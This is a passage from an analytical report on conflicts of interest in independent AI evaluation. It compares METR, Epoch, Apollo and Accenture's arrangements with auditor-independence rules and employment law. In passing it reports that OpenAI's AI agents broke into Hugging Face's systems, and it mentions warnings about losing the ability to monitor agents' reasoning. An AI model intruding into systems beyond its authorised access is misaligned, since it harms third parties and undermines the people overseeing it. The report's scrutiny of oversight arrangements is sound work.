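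A better compromise would be to ban individuals from moving directly between rivals but let the organization work with both. Separate teams could collect the same agreed measurements at each company, and a small third group could compare only the results. Accounting firms with competing clients similarly use separate teams. This arrangement would still miss surprises that nobody had thought to measure, and the third group would know a great deal. But it could see that one company was improving faster without necessarily knowing how, and the method would be much more useful to a competitor than the fact of the improvement.

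### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The study took about 11 weeks and drew on interviews and what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data". Even so, Anthropic referred to its unreleased models by codenames that METR understood to be different from the internal ones.

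METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has under the October embedding agreement, which Anthropic describes as separate. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

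The missing evidence concerned the questions readers would most want to check. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and that it had seen no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said its view of bottlenecks had changed during the assessment, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Other experts might therefore have read it differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

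Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

The second reason is a good one, because if AI-assisted research is dangerous partly because it is fast, publishing the best methods could make the whole industry more dangerous. But both reasons justify removing the same information, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its market position. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and McCandlish said it would publish its own analysis of the acceleration in the coming weeks. It could then choose which facts to release to support its account.

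The published findings included METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply removing criticism. A company trying to hide embarrassing conclusions would have had good reason to object to that sentence's publication.

Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full 100-page report and publish whether it agreed with METR's conclusions. More people would then see secrets that Anthropic wants to keep from its rivals, but far fewer than if Anthropic published the evidence.

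### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators often learn about problems from a developer's own staff, who have to decide how much they can say. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during an investigation that summer, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

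That investigation shows how much an evaluator can depend on such a contact. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what they had. They later praised the access OpenAI gave them and stood by their findings. They also admitted that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outside investigators had affected how they wrote and redacted their report.

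OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says an internal investigation found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI said it forgives good-faith mistakes and that many of its staff work productively with outside safety organizations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, though OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

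The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

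Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter says he had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that other staff would learn from the dismissals not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

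The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the additional breach was, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation they say nobody has explained to them. An employee could also have broken a rule while believing he was doing his job. Neither side has publicly accused METR of passing OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, which suggests that it did not pull back completely. But all three researchers saw the November programme as a retreat from the employee-like access Altman had promised.

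The new programme relies on lists of approved employees. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

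An approved list makes it clearer whom employees may talk to, but it also lets OpenAI know when an unapproved employee wants to raise a problem. Anthropic is more open and encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That encouragement would be more credible if Anthropic guaranteed in writing that it won't punish employees for answering METR's questions in good faith.

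## Epoch AI and Mechanize: staff who move between evaluators and AI companies

Evaluators' staff take what they know with them when they change jobs. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that makes training material for AI agents. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and tracks the industry's progress. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022. Fortune reported that he was about to leave for Mechanize and that Barnett had already left Epoch.

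### Supplier or competitor

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, said they would make simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for automating the whole economy. In a simulated workplace, an AI agent attempts a task, software scores the result, and the developer uses the scores as rewards in training. Software development was the first target, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

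Mechanize therefore supplies AI developers and doesn't compete with them. Its competitors are other sellers of training material, such as Scale AI. The founders named no customers in their announcement, but TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Mechanize was working with Anthropic. Both companies declined to comment. If the sources were right, what the founders had learned about other developers at Epoch could have helped Anthropic through the products it bought.

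Conflict-of-interest rules about competitors can fail to cover suppliers such as Mechanize. An evaluator with a second job there could test OpenAI's models and truthfully answer "no" to AEF-1's employment question, because Mechanize is neither OpenAI nor its direct competitor.

Some investors had closer ties to developers. Sholto Douglas was a researcher at Anthropic, and Daniel Gross ran Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer. Gross and another investor, Nat Friedman, joined Meta that summer. The others were podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marcus Abramovitch, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. The founders listed these people as individuals, so the announcement doesn't show that Anthropic or any other developer owned part of Mechanize.

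Much of the criticism was about the company's goal. Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and said his plan was the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Other critics thought Mechanize would damage Epoch's reputation, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025). One Epoch director seemed to agree, posting sarcastically that the news was just what they had wanted for their birthday.

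The founders argued that automating all work could bring vast abundance and much higher living standards. They also put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total that the world's workers earn. This answers Elmore but not the concern about Epoch, which publishes research on how fast AI is advancing. Three of its researchers had started a company that would profit from rapid automation. The founders didn't say when they had begun planning the company, so readers can't tell which of their work at Epoch came after that.

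### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch had been through another dispute three months earlier, over a test called FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. A model submits its answer as a computer program and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Epoch introduced the test in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems secret, which press coverage presented as a way to stop AI companies from training on them.

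But OpenAI had paid for the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

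Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. Epoch asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had set a record of about 25% on the test. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper but didn't explain the ownership and access until January 2025, after a public complaint.

Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that OpenAI was the funder. They had signed NDAs and followed strict rules, such as not discussing the problems by email, to keep the questions from leaking. Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, apologized and said that Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but hadn't named it. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder or its access. Epoch later said that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the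 sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. In that case, Epoch could have warned every contributor, without breaching the contract, that an AI company was paying.

Besiroglu wrote as if the held-out set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch was still developing it. So when OpenAI announced its record score, nobody outside the company could check it on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. The lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide o3's development. Besiroglu said OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

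When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different problem sets and amounts of computing power. The gap between Epoch's score and OpenAI's shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

### The advantage of owning the test

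A developer that owns a test can benefit from it without training on the answers. It can run the test on every experimental version of a model, see which kinds of problem each version fails, and use the results to choose its next experiment. A rival such as xAI gets a score only when Epoch tests one of its models. The owner can also keep its scores private until it gets a good one.

A hypothetical example shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 20% of such problems on average, and tests them all on the 250 problems whose solutions it has. Luck typically moves a score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 25% on average, compared with 20% for an equally good rival that Epoch tests once. In practice, versions of one model tend to solve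 the same problems, so the real advantage would be smaller.

The 50 held-out problems wouldn't reveal this. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would usually get between 5 and 15 right, or 10% to 30%, which is too wide a range to expose an advantage of five points. The held-out set would be much better at catching a model that had memorized the solutions, because such a model might solve most of the 250 problems but only a few of the 50. Even this check works only if OpenAI, which has the held-out questions, hasn't paid someone to solve them. There is no public evidence that it has.

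Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to make both public. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. Our World in Data now notes next to its chart of FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the test and has models among those tested. But OpenAI kept its ownership and commissioned a harder set of problems. Removing its advantage would require giving every developer the same access or none.

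Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath before he invested in Mechanize. The two projects also need similar skills. Both writing a FrontierMath problem and building a simulated workplace for training AI agents require someone to invent a task that current models can't do and a way for software to mark it. Epoch's researchers could therefore use much of their skill as evaluators at a company that helps make models more capable, without taking any confidential files.

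### From OpenAI to METR

People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated there, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He joined METR. According to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, he worked on OpenAI's economic research team and helped write a study of how people use ChatGPT.

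METR credits Cunningham under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that Cunningham's previous job at OpenAI doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. METR didn't have to list it there because he had already left. METR hasn't hidden the job, but readers would have had to look up each contributor to find it.

The assessment began about five months after Cunningham left OpenAI, and it covered OpenAI and three of its rivals, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It is hard to say which way this would bias someone, because a former employee may still feel loyal to a company, own shares in it or resent it. Nothing public suggests that Cunningham's past affected the findings, and his credit doesn't show how much say he had in the conclusions. METR could easily have mentioned his old job in the report.

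Past consulting work can raise the same problem. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested how GPT-4o and other models handle mental health. A 48-month disclosure rule like the one at *PNAS* would cover Cunningham's job and almost certainly Hewitt's consulting.

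### Job talks during an assessment

A job an evaluator hopes to get may influence her more than one she has left. Bak-Coleman notes, citing METR's disclosures in the published report, that one evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the talks anyway. Its policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain.

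The timing made the conflict more serious. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that same month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares, so an evaluator hoping to join Anthropic could have had a personal interest in how investors received the report. METR published criticism of Anthropic's own risk report, so it wasn't obviously lenient, but readers can't know whether an evaluator with no prospect of a job there would have been more critical.

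There was also a risk of leaks. The data Anthropic gave METR for the assessment, listed by thezvi, included its training compute, efficiency gains, forecasts for a future model and records of which employees were responsible for progress. Anyone who took that knowledge to OpenAI could have told it which methods to copy and whom to hire. But the talks were with Anthropic, so its rivals had more reason to worry. METR had examined OpenAI, Google and Meta earlier that year, and a researcher who had worked on those assessments could have taken the companies' secrets to Anthropic. It is unclear whether this evaluator had worked on them.

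Recusal would have dealt with the bias, but the evaluation would have lost someone who already understood the data. METR could require staff to report job talks at once and stop work on that company until the talks end. The rule would have to apply only when the evaluator shows interest, since otherwise a developer could get rid of a tough evaluator by offering her a job. Recusal wouldn't prevent leaks, however.

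### What trade-secret law protects

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and a similar California law, a company can sue someone who uses or reveals such information in breach of a duty to keep it secret, as well as a new employer that knowingly benefits. Courts generally protect memorized information as well as written records.

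Trade secret law doesn't cover a person's general skill and experience. Mechanize's founders were free to use what they had learned about designing hard tasks, but would have risked a lawsuit by selling FrontierMath's unpublished solutions. The line is less clear for someone who has worked at an AI developer. They can use their skill at spotting a failing training run, but if Anthropic's last run failed, that fact and the reason for it are probably secret.

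Trade-secret law, like NDAs, works best when someone has copied files. Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million.

An NDA can cover information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret and specify what the evaluator must return. But California courts may refuse to enforce an NDA so broad that it effectively stops someone from working in their field.

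### Non-competes in California

A non-compete clause bars a person from working for a competitor, usually for a fixed time after they leave, so the former employer doesn't have to prove a leak. English courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, voids nearly all of them for employees. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's highest court struck down a clause that restricted a tax manager at an accounting firm, and refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for employers there to include such a clause in a contract.

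So if a METR researcher promised not to join OpenAI for a year after working inside Anthropic, neither METR nor Anthropic could normally enforce that promise. Some courts elsewhere have stopped people from taking jobs even without a non-compete. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for about five months, because he could hardly avoid using what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. A California appeals court rejected this reasoning in 2002. Federal trade-secret law also bars judges from restricting someone's employment merely because of what the person knows.

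Developers and evaluators in California can still forbid current employees to work for a competitor. They can also sue someone who has used their trade secrets or is clearly about to. The buyer of a business gets more protection, because California lets owners who sell their company agree not to compete with it afterwards. When OpenAI bought Promptfoo, it could have asked the founders for such a promise, but this would have protected OpenAI and not the developers whose models Promptfoo's customers had tested.

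### Agreements between businesses

California treats contracts between businesses more leniently. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), its highest court held that restrictions in these contracts aren't automatically void and that judges should weigh their benefits and harms to competition. Anthropic could therefore ask METR to keep anyone who has worked inside Anthropic off OpenAI assignments for the next six months. A court would probably enforce that restriction if the period is reasonable. The researcher could still resign from METR and join OpenAI immediately.

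A promise not to hire someone is harder to defend, since it limits workers who never agreed to it. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a consulting firm's contract that barred a client from hiring any of the firm's staff. The client had hired someone who hadn't worked on its project. The court left open whether a narrower ban, covering only staff who had worked on the project, would be valid. Anthropic might therefore be able to promise METR that for a year it won't hire the six people working in its offices.

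OpenAI and Anthropic would take a bigger legal risk by agreeing with each other not to hire evaluators than by each adopting its own waiting period, similar to the one-year rule for some financial auditors. In 2010, the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. But the first developer to adopt its own waiting period would give up good candidates whom its rivals could still hire.

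An evaluator can also pay for a cooling-off period. A researcher who stays on METR's payroll for six months, away from confidential work, can't work for OpenAI during that time. But she can resign, and an AI company could easily cover the lost pay with a signing bonus.

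## Financial auditors who serve or compete with rivals

Publicly traded companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts every year. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit almost all of the largest American companies, so competitors often share an auditor. EY, for instance, has audited Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta for years. Auditors can see a company's contracts, board minutes, forecasts and what each product costs to make, all of which would interest a competitor.

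Accounting rules deal in detail with an auditor's ties to the company it audits, but only briefly with ties to that company's competitors, and mostly as a question of confidentiality.

### The SEC's independence rule

The main American rule is Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator (*§ 210.2–01*, 2021). Under this rule, auditors aren't independent if they can't judge impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they can't. METR's very similar test for a conflict refers to a reasonable outsider.

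In applying this test, the SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a "mutual or conflicting interest", and also whether auditors would be checking their own work, acting as the client's managers or employees, or promoting the client's cause. A mutual interest tends to make an auditor lenient. A stake in the client's competitor would be a conflicting interest, so the general test could cover it even though none of the rule's specific bans do.

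In practice, the test covers the auditor's ties to the client. The Center for Audit Quality, an American industry group, advises auditors to consider all their relationships with the company, its managers and its directors (CAQ, 2021). If EY audits Coca-Cola and sells tax advice to PepsiCo, the tax advice isn't a relationship with Coca-Cola, and few investors would doubt the audit because of it.

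Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, said in 2021 that judging independence is not a "checklist compliance exercise", according to the law firm Norris McLaughlin. The SEC has a long list of specific bans, but an auditor who complies with all of them can still fail its general test of independence. AEF-1, by contrast, relies heavily on a checklist.

Several of these bans are stricter than anything in AEF-1. An audit firm loses its independence if the client makes, or agrees to make, any direct investment in it. By that standard, Anthropic's small stake would bar Goodfire from evaluating Anthropic, whereas AEF-1 would bar it only if Anthropic controlled Goodfire. But the ban wouldn't stop Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI, because Anthropic wouldn't be the client and OpenAI's attempt to buy Goodfire never led to an agreement.

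The SEC also has stricter rules for job talks like those between METR's evaluator and Anthropic. It can excuse a firm when an individual unknowingly breaks the independence rules, but the largest firms qualify only if they have certain policies. One must require partners and staff on an audit to promptly report job negotiations with the client. The firm must then remove them from the audit immediately and review the work they have already done. METR disclosed the talks but didn't report taking either step.

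A merger can suddenly create a forbidden tie, for example when a client buys a company that its auditor is in business with. Under a 2020 SEC rule change covering such inadvertent breaches, an auditor that was following the rules before the merger has up to six months afterwards to end the tie. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if a developer bought a start-up that the evaluator had a business deal with.

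### The one-year rule

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress introduced a cooling-off period in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or similar officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the year before the current audit began. The SEC extends this ban to other jobs with influence over the accounts, including director and general counsel, but exempts most people who spent ten hours or less on the audit.

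The wait is often longer than a year. The SEC counts an audit as starting the day after the company files its previous annual report. Suppose a company with a calendar financial year always files on 1 March, and an auditor leaves its audit team in September 2026. She was on the team for part of the year before the 2027 audit starts, so if she became the company's finance chief in 2027, her old firm would lose the client. To avoid this, she could start in January 2028 at the earliest, sixteen months after leaving the team.

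The rule restricts the audit firm but leaves the employee free to take the job, so it works in California, where courts would refuse to enforce a non-compete clause. AI evaluators could adopt the same approach. If Anthropic hired a METR researcher who had just assessed it, METR would have to stop assessing Anthropic for a year. Anthropic would have a reason to wait before hiring her, unless it wanted to get rid of METR. A listed company that drops its auditor has to find another and announce the change, but no law requires an AI developer to replace an evaluator.

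The one-year rule doesn't apply to an auditor who joins a client's competitor. Coca-Cola's auditor is EY and PepsiCo's is KPMG, so the EY partner in charge of Coca-Cola's audit could become PepsiCo's finance chief the next day. The partner would still have a duty to keep Coca-Cola's secrets. Congress designed the rule to stop auditors from going easy on former colleagues or future employers, not to prevent leaks.

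### How one firm can audit two competitors

The code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants forbids accountants to reveal a client's confidential information without permission or a legal reason, or to use it to benefit themselves or anyone else. They must also guard against accidental disclosure, including in social settings. The duty continues after the work ends, although accountants who change jobs may use their general experience.

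Under the code, a conflict arises when two clients' interests clash over the particular matter the accountant is working on, for example when both are bidding for the same company. Competition between the clients is not a conflict in itself. The accountant's own interests can also conflict with a client's. One of the code's examples is an accountant who advises a client on its competitive position while having a joint venture or similar interest with one of the client's major competitors.

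When there is a conflict, the code suggests separate teams with clear rules on confidentiality, and a review by someone outside both teams. Firms can restrict access to files, keep data apart physically and electronically, and have staff sign confidentiality agreements. The accountant must decide whether the client needs to give explicit consent. If not, general notice may be enough, such as a contract clause stating that the firm also works for others in the industry. If explicit consent is necessary and the client refuses, the accountant must turn down or end the work that creates the conflict.

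In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered how far an information barrier can be trusted. KPMG had learned a great deal about Prince Jefri of Brunei's finances while helping him with a private lawsuit. It then agreed to investigate the Brunei Investment Agency, which he used to run, and set up a barrier to keep the investigators from learning what their colleagues knew. The court stopped KPMG from doing the work because, although nobody had proved a leak, the firm couldn't show that there was no real risk of one. Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, thought a barrier should normally be an established part of a firm's structure, not created for the occasion.

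He treated ordinary audits differently. The names of a firm's audit clients are public, so he reasoned that companies accept that their auditor may also work for competitors, as long as it keeps each client's information confidential. AI developers could consent in much the same way if every evaluator named the companies it works for. METR's policy of hiding some of its projects, even from its own staff, makes that harder.

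The client's consent addresses only the risk of leaks. Coca-Cola can accept the risk that its auditor will reveal its secrets to PepsiCo, because those secrets are its own. But it can't waive the independence requirements of Rule 2-01 on behalf of investors, whom a biased audit would mislead. Similarly, Anthropic's agreement to an evaluator with ties to OpenAI is good evidence that Anthropic isn't too worried about leaks, but it doesn't assure the public that the findings are fair.

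### Evidence from shared auditors and banks

Companies don't entirely trust these safeguards. In *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice*, Aobdia (2015) found that American companies were less likely to share an auditor with a competitor when they had more to lose from a leak, even though an audit firm with several clients in an industry knows that industry better.

In *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, Asker and Ljungqvist (2010) found a similar pattern among investment banks. A bank that helps a company sell shares or bonds learns about the company's plans before investors do. Companies tended to avoid their competitors' banks, particularly in industries where one company's decisions strongly affect another's profits. This could have other explanations, such as banks turning down their clients' competitors, so the researchers also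 looked at bank mergers. A merger can leave two competitors sharing a bank when neither chose to, and companies in this position were more likely to leave.

Both studies are evidence that companies fear leaks through a shared auditor or bank. Companies would avoid sharing one if leaks were common, but also if no leak had ever happened and executives only thought one might. Google's decision to pull back from Scale after Meta's investment is also evidence of fear, and doesn't establish that a leak occurred.

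*Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to showing that information passes between an auditor's clients. The study compared takeovers of listed companies by whether the buyer and the target had the same auditor before the deal. In nearly a quarter of the deals, they did. Buyers in those deals paid a smaller premium over the target's market price. When the deal was announced, the buyer's shares did better than in other takeovers and the target's did worse. Companies were also more likely to get their first takeover bid from another client of their own auditor.

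These results are consistent with auditors telling buyers about targets' weaknesses. The effects were also stronger when the same local office audited both companies, which suggests that information passed between people who worked together. But a buyer's accountants can often see the target's records with its permission, and they may understand those records better if their own firm audited the target. *Common Auditors in M&A Transactions* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2016), published in the same journal issue, also found that shared auditors were linked to better deals. Its explanation is that shared auditors reduce uncertainty for both sides.

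A leak explains the lower premium better than reduced uncertainty does, because a buyer who is surer of what it is getting should usually be willing to pay more. The lower premium doesn't prove a leak, though, because better information can also stop a buyer from overpaying. The study suggests that information favourable to buyers moves through shared auditors, but doesn't show whether anyone broke a rule. It also examines buyers and targets, which are often not competitors.

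Auditors also spread their methods between clients. Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe (2014), in *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability*, found that two companies in the same industry reported more similar earnings when the same Big Four firm audited both. Each audit firm interprets accounting rules in its own way, and its clients' accounts come to reflect that. Investors benefit because the accounts are easier to compare, and nobody has to reveal a secret. An AI evaluator's preferred method of monitoring agents could spread between developers in the same way, but one developer may have wanted to keep that method from another.

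### Auditors who sell what their clients sell

Auditors rarely compete with the companies they audit, because accounting firms don't make products such as cars or drugs. The main exception is consulting. PwC audited IBM in the 1990s while its consulting arm competed with IBM to install computer systems for large companies. The conflict ended in 2002, when IBM bought the consulting arm for about $3.5 billion.

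Regulators worried much more about firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in 2000, tightened the limits on such services but allowed much of the computer consulting that the SEC had wanted to ban. That year, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen, which had approved Enron's misleading accounts, stopped auditing listed companies in 2002.

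Sarbanes-Oxley then banned auditors from providing most such services to their audit clients, including designing the computer systems that produce the accounts. EY, KPMG and PwC had all sold or separated their consulting arms by the end of 2002, though the law didn't require it, and they later built new ones. An audit firm can still sell consulting to its client's competitors, because the ban applies only to audit clients. In 2020 Britain's accounting regulator told the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from the rest of the business, with their own boards and without subsidies from consulting. The separation too was mainly meant to protect audit quality rather than clients' secrets.

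The case closest to AI evaluation involved EY (then called Ernst & Young), which in the 1990s audited PeopleSoft, a company that sold software for managing staff and payroll. EY's consultants also earned large sums by installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies, and its tax department sold a product that contained PeopleSoft code and paid PeopleSoft royalties on the sales. In 2004 an SEC judge ruled that EY had broken the independence rules by going into business with its client, though the SEC hadn't accused it of getting PeopleSoft's accounts wrong. The judge ordered EY to pay back about $1.7 million in audit fees and barred it from accepting new listed audit clients for six months.

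No rule specifically bans an audit firm from entering its client's trade and using what it learned in the audit, though the duty of confidentiality and the SEC's general test still apply. This is presumably because the situation seldom arises. It is more common in AI, where evaluators and developers need similar skills. Goodfire works on new training methods, for example, and the founders of Mechanize moved from making benchmarks to making training material.

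### Accenture's business with Anthropic and its rivals

Accenture used to be Andersen Consulting, the sister firm of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. It broke away in 2000, before the Enron scandal, in a dispute over money and Arthur Andersen's decision to build a competing consulting business. Accenture doesn't audit accounts, so the SEC's Rule 2-01 doesn't apply to it, and Anthropic hasn't claimed that Accenture meets the SEC's standards. The rule is still a useful test because auditing has dealt with similar business ties.

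Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the evaluation work. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, then a London company with about 400 employees, in January 2026. Faculty's staff are to test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

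Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained to use it, and the companies planned to invest together in a centre for designing new products. They also launched a joint product for companies that want to use Claude Code in software development. Accenture has since advertised Cyber.AI, a security product it launched with Anthropic.

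Eight days before that announcement, Accenture (2025) announced a similar deal with OpenAI. Accenture would give ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff and help clients build AI agents with OpenAI's tools. It was also helping OpenAI "rapidly scale its own business", partly by designing some of OpenAI's internal operations. Accenture also controls Avanade, a consulting company it founded with Microsoft, and has long-standing partnerships with Google and Amazon.

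Anthropic's evaluation deal with Accenture isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's statement that Accenture will work with other AI developers "in similar capacities". If OpenAI became one of them, Accenture would be an evaluator and business partner of both companies.

### Testing Faculty against the rules

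The SEC treats an accounting firm's parent company, subsidiaries and associated businesses as part of the firm. By that standard, Accenture's deals would count as Faculty's even though other parts of Accenture made them, and even if a strict internal barrier separated those parts from Faculty.

Accenture would fail the SEC's test on business relationships. Auditors may not have any direct business relationship with a client, however small, unless they are providing professional services or buying from the client as an ordinary customer. Accenture could probably defend its own use of Claude as an ordinary purchase, but that exception wouldn't cover a joint product, a shared investment and a business group named after Accenture and Anthropic. The arrangement closely resembles EY's with PeopleSoft, in which EY also installed its client's software and sold a product built on it.

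Accenture would also have trouble passing the general test. It advises banks and hospitals to use Claude, so a finding by Faculty that Claude was unsafe would cast doubt on advice Accenture had already sold. A reasonable investor would probably see both a mutual interest and an evaluator checking its own firm's work.

Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can make a reasonable case that it meets them. Neither company has announced owning shares in the other. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, which is only a guess based on the planned investment, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. METR and other nonprofits would find it much harder to do without a payment of that size.

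A client that is small for the whole firm can be very important to the people doing the work. The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the most important client of the Houston office, which ran the audit. Similarly, a payment from Anthropic that is small for Accenture could be most of Faculty's income. Accenture could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing Faculty's budget and not tying its managers' pay to Anthropic's business.

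| Test | Accenture's ties to Anthropic | Accenture's ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SEC ban on business relationships | Fails because of the joint product and shared investment | No specific ban on ties to a client's competitor |
| SEC reasonable-investor test | Probably fails | Unclear, since the test centres on the client |
| International ethics code | Allows the work only if safeguards can reduce the threat to objectivity | May require separate teams and Anthropic's consent |
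| Open letter's ban on other significant business with frontier AI companies | Fails | Probably fails |
| Anthropic's published criteria | Passes on equity, debatable on dependence | No specific criterion known |

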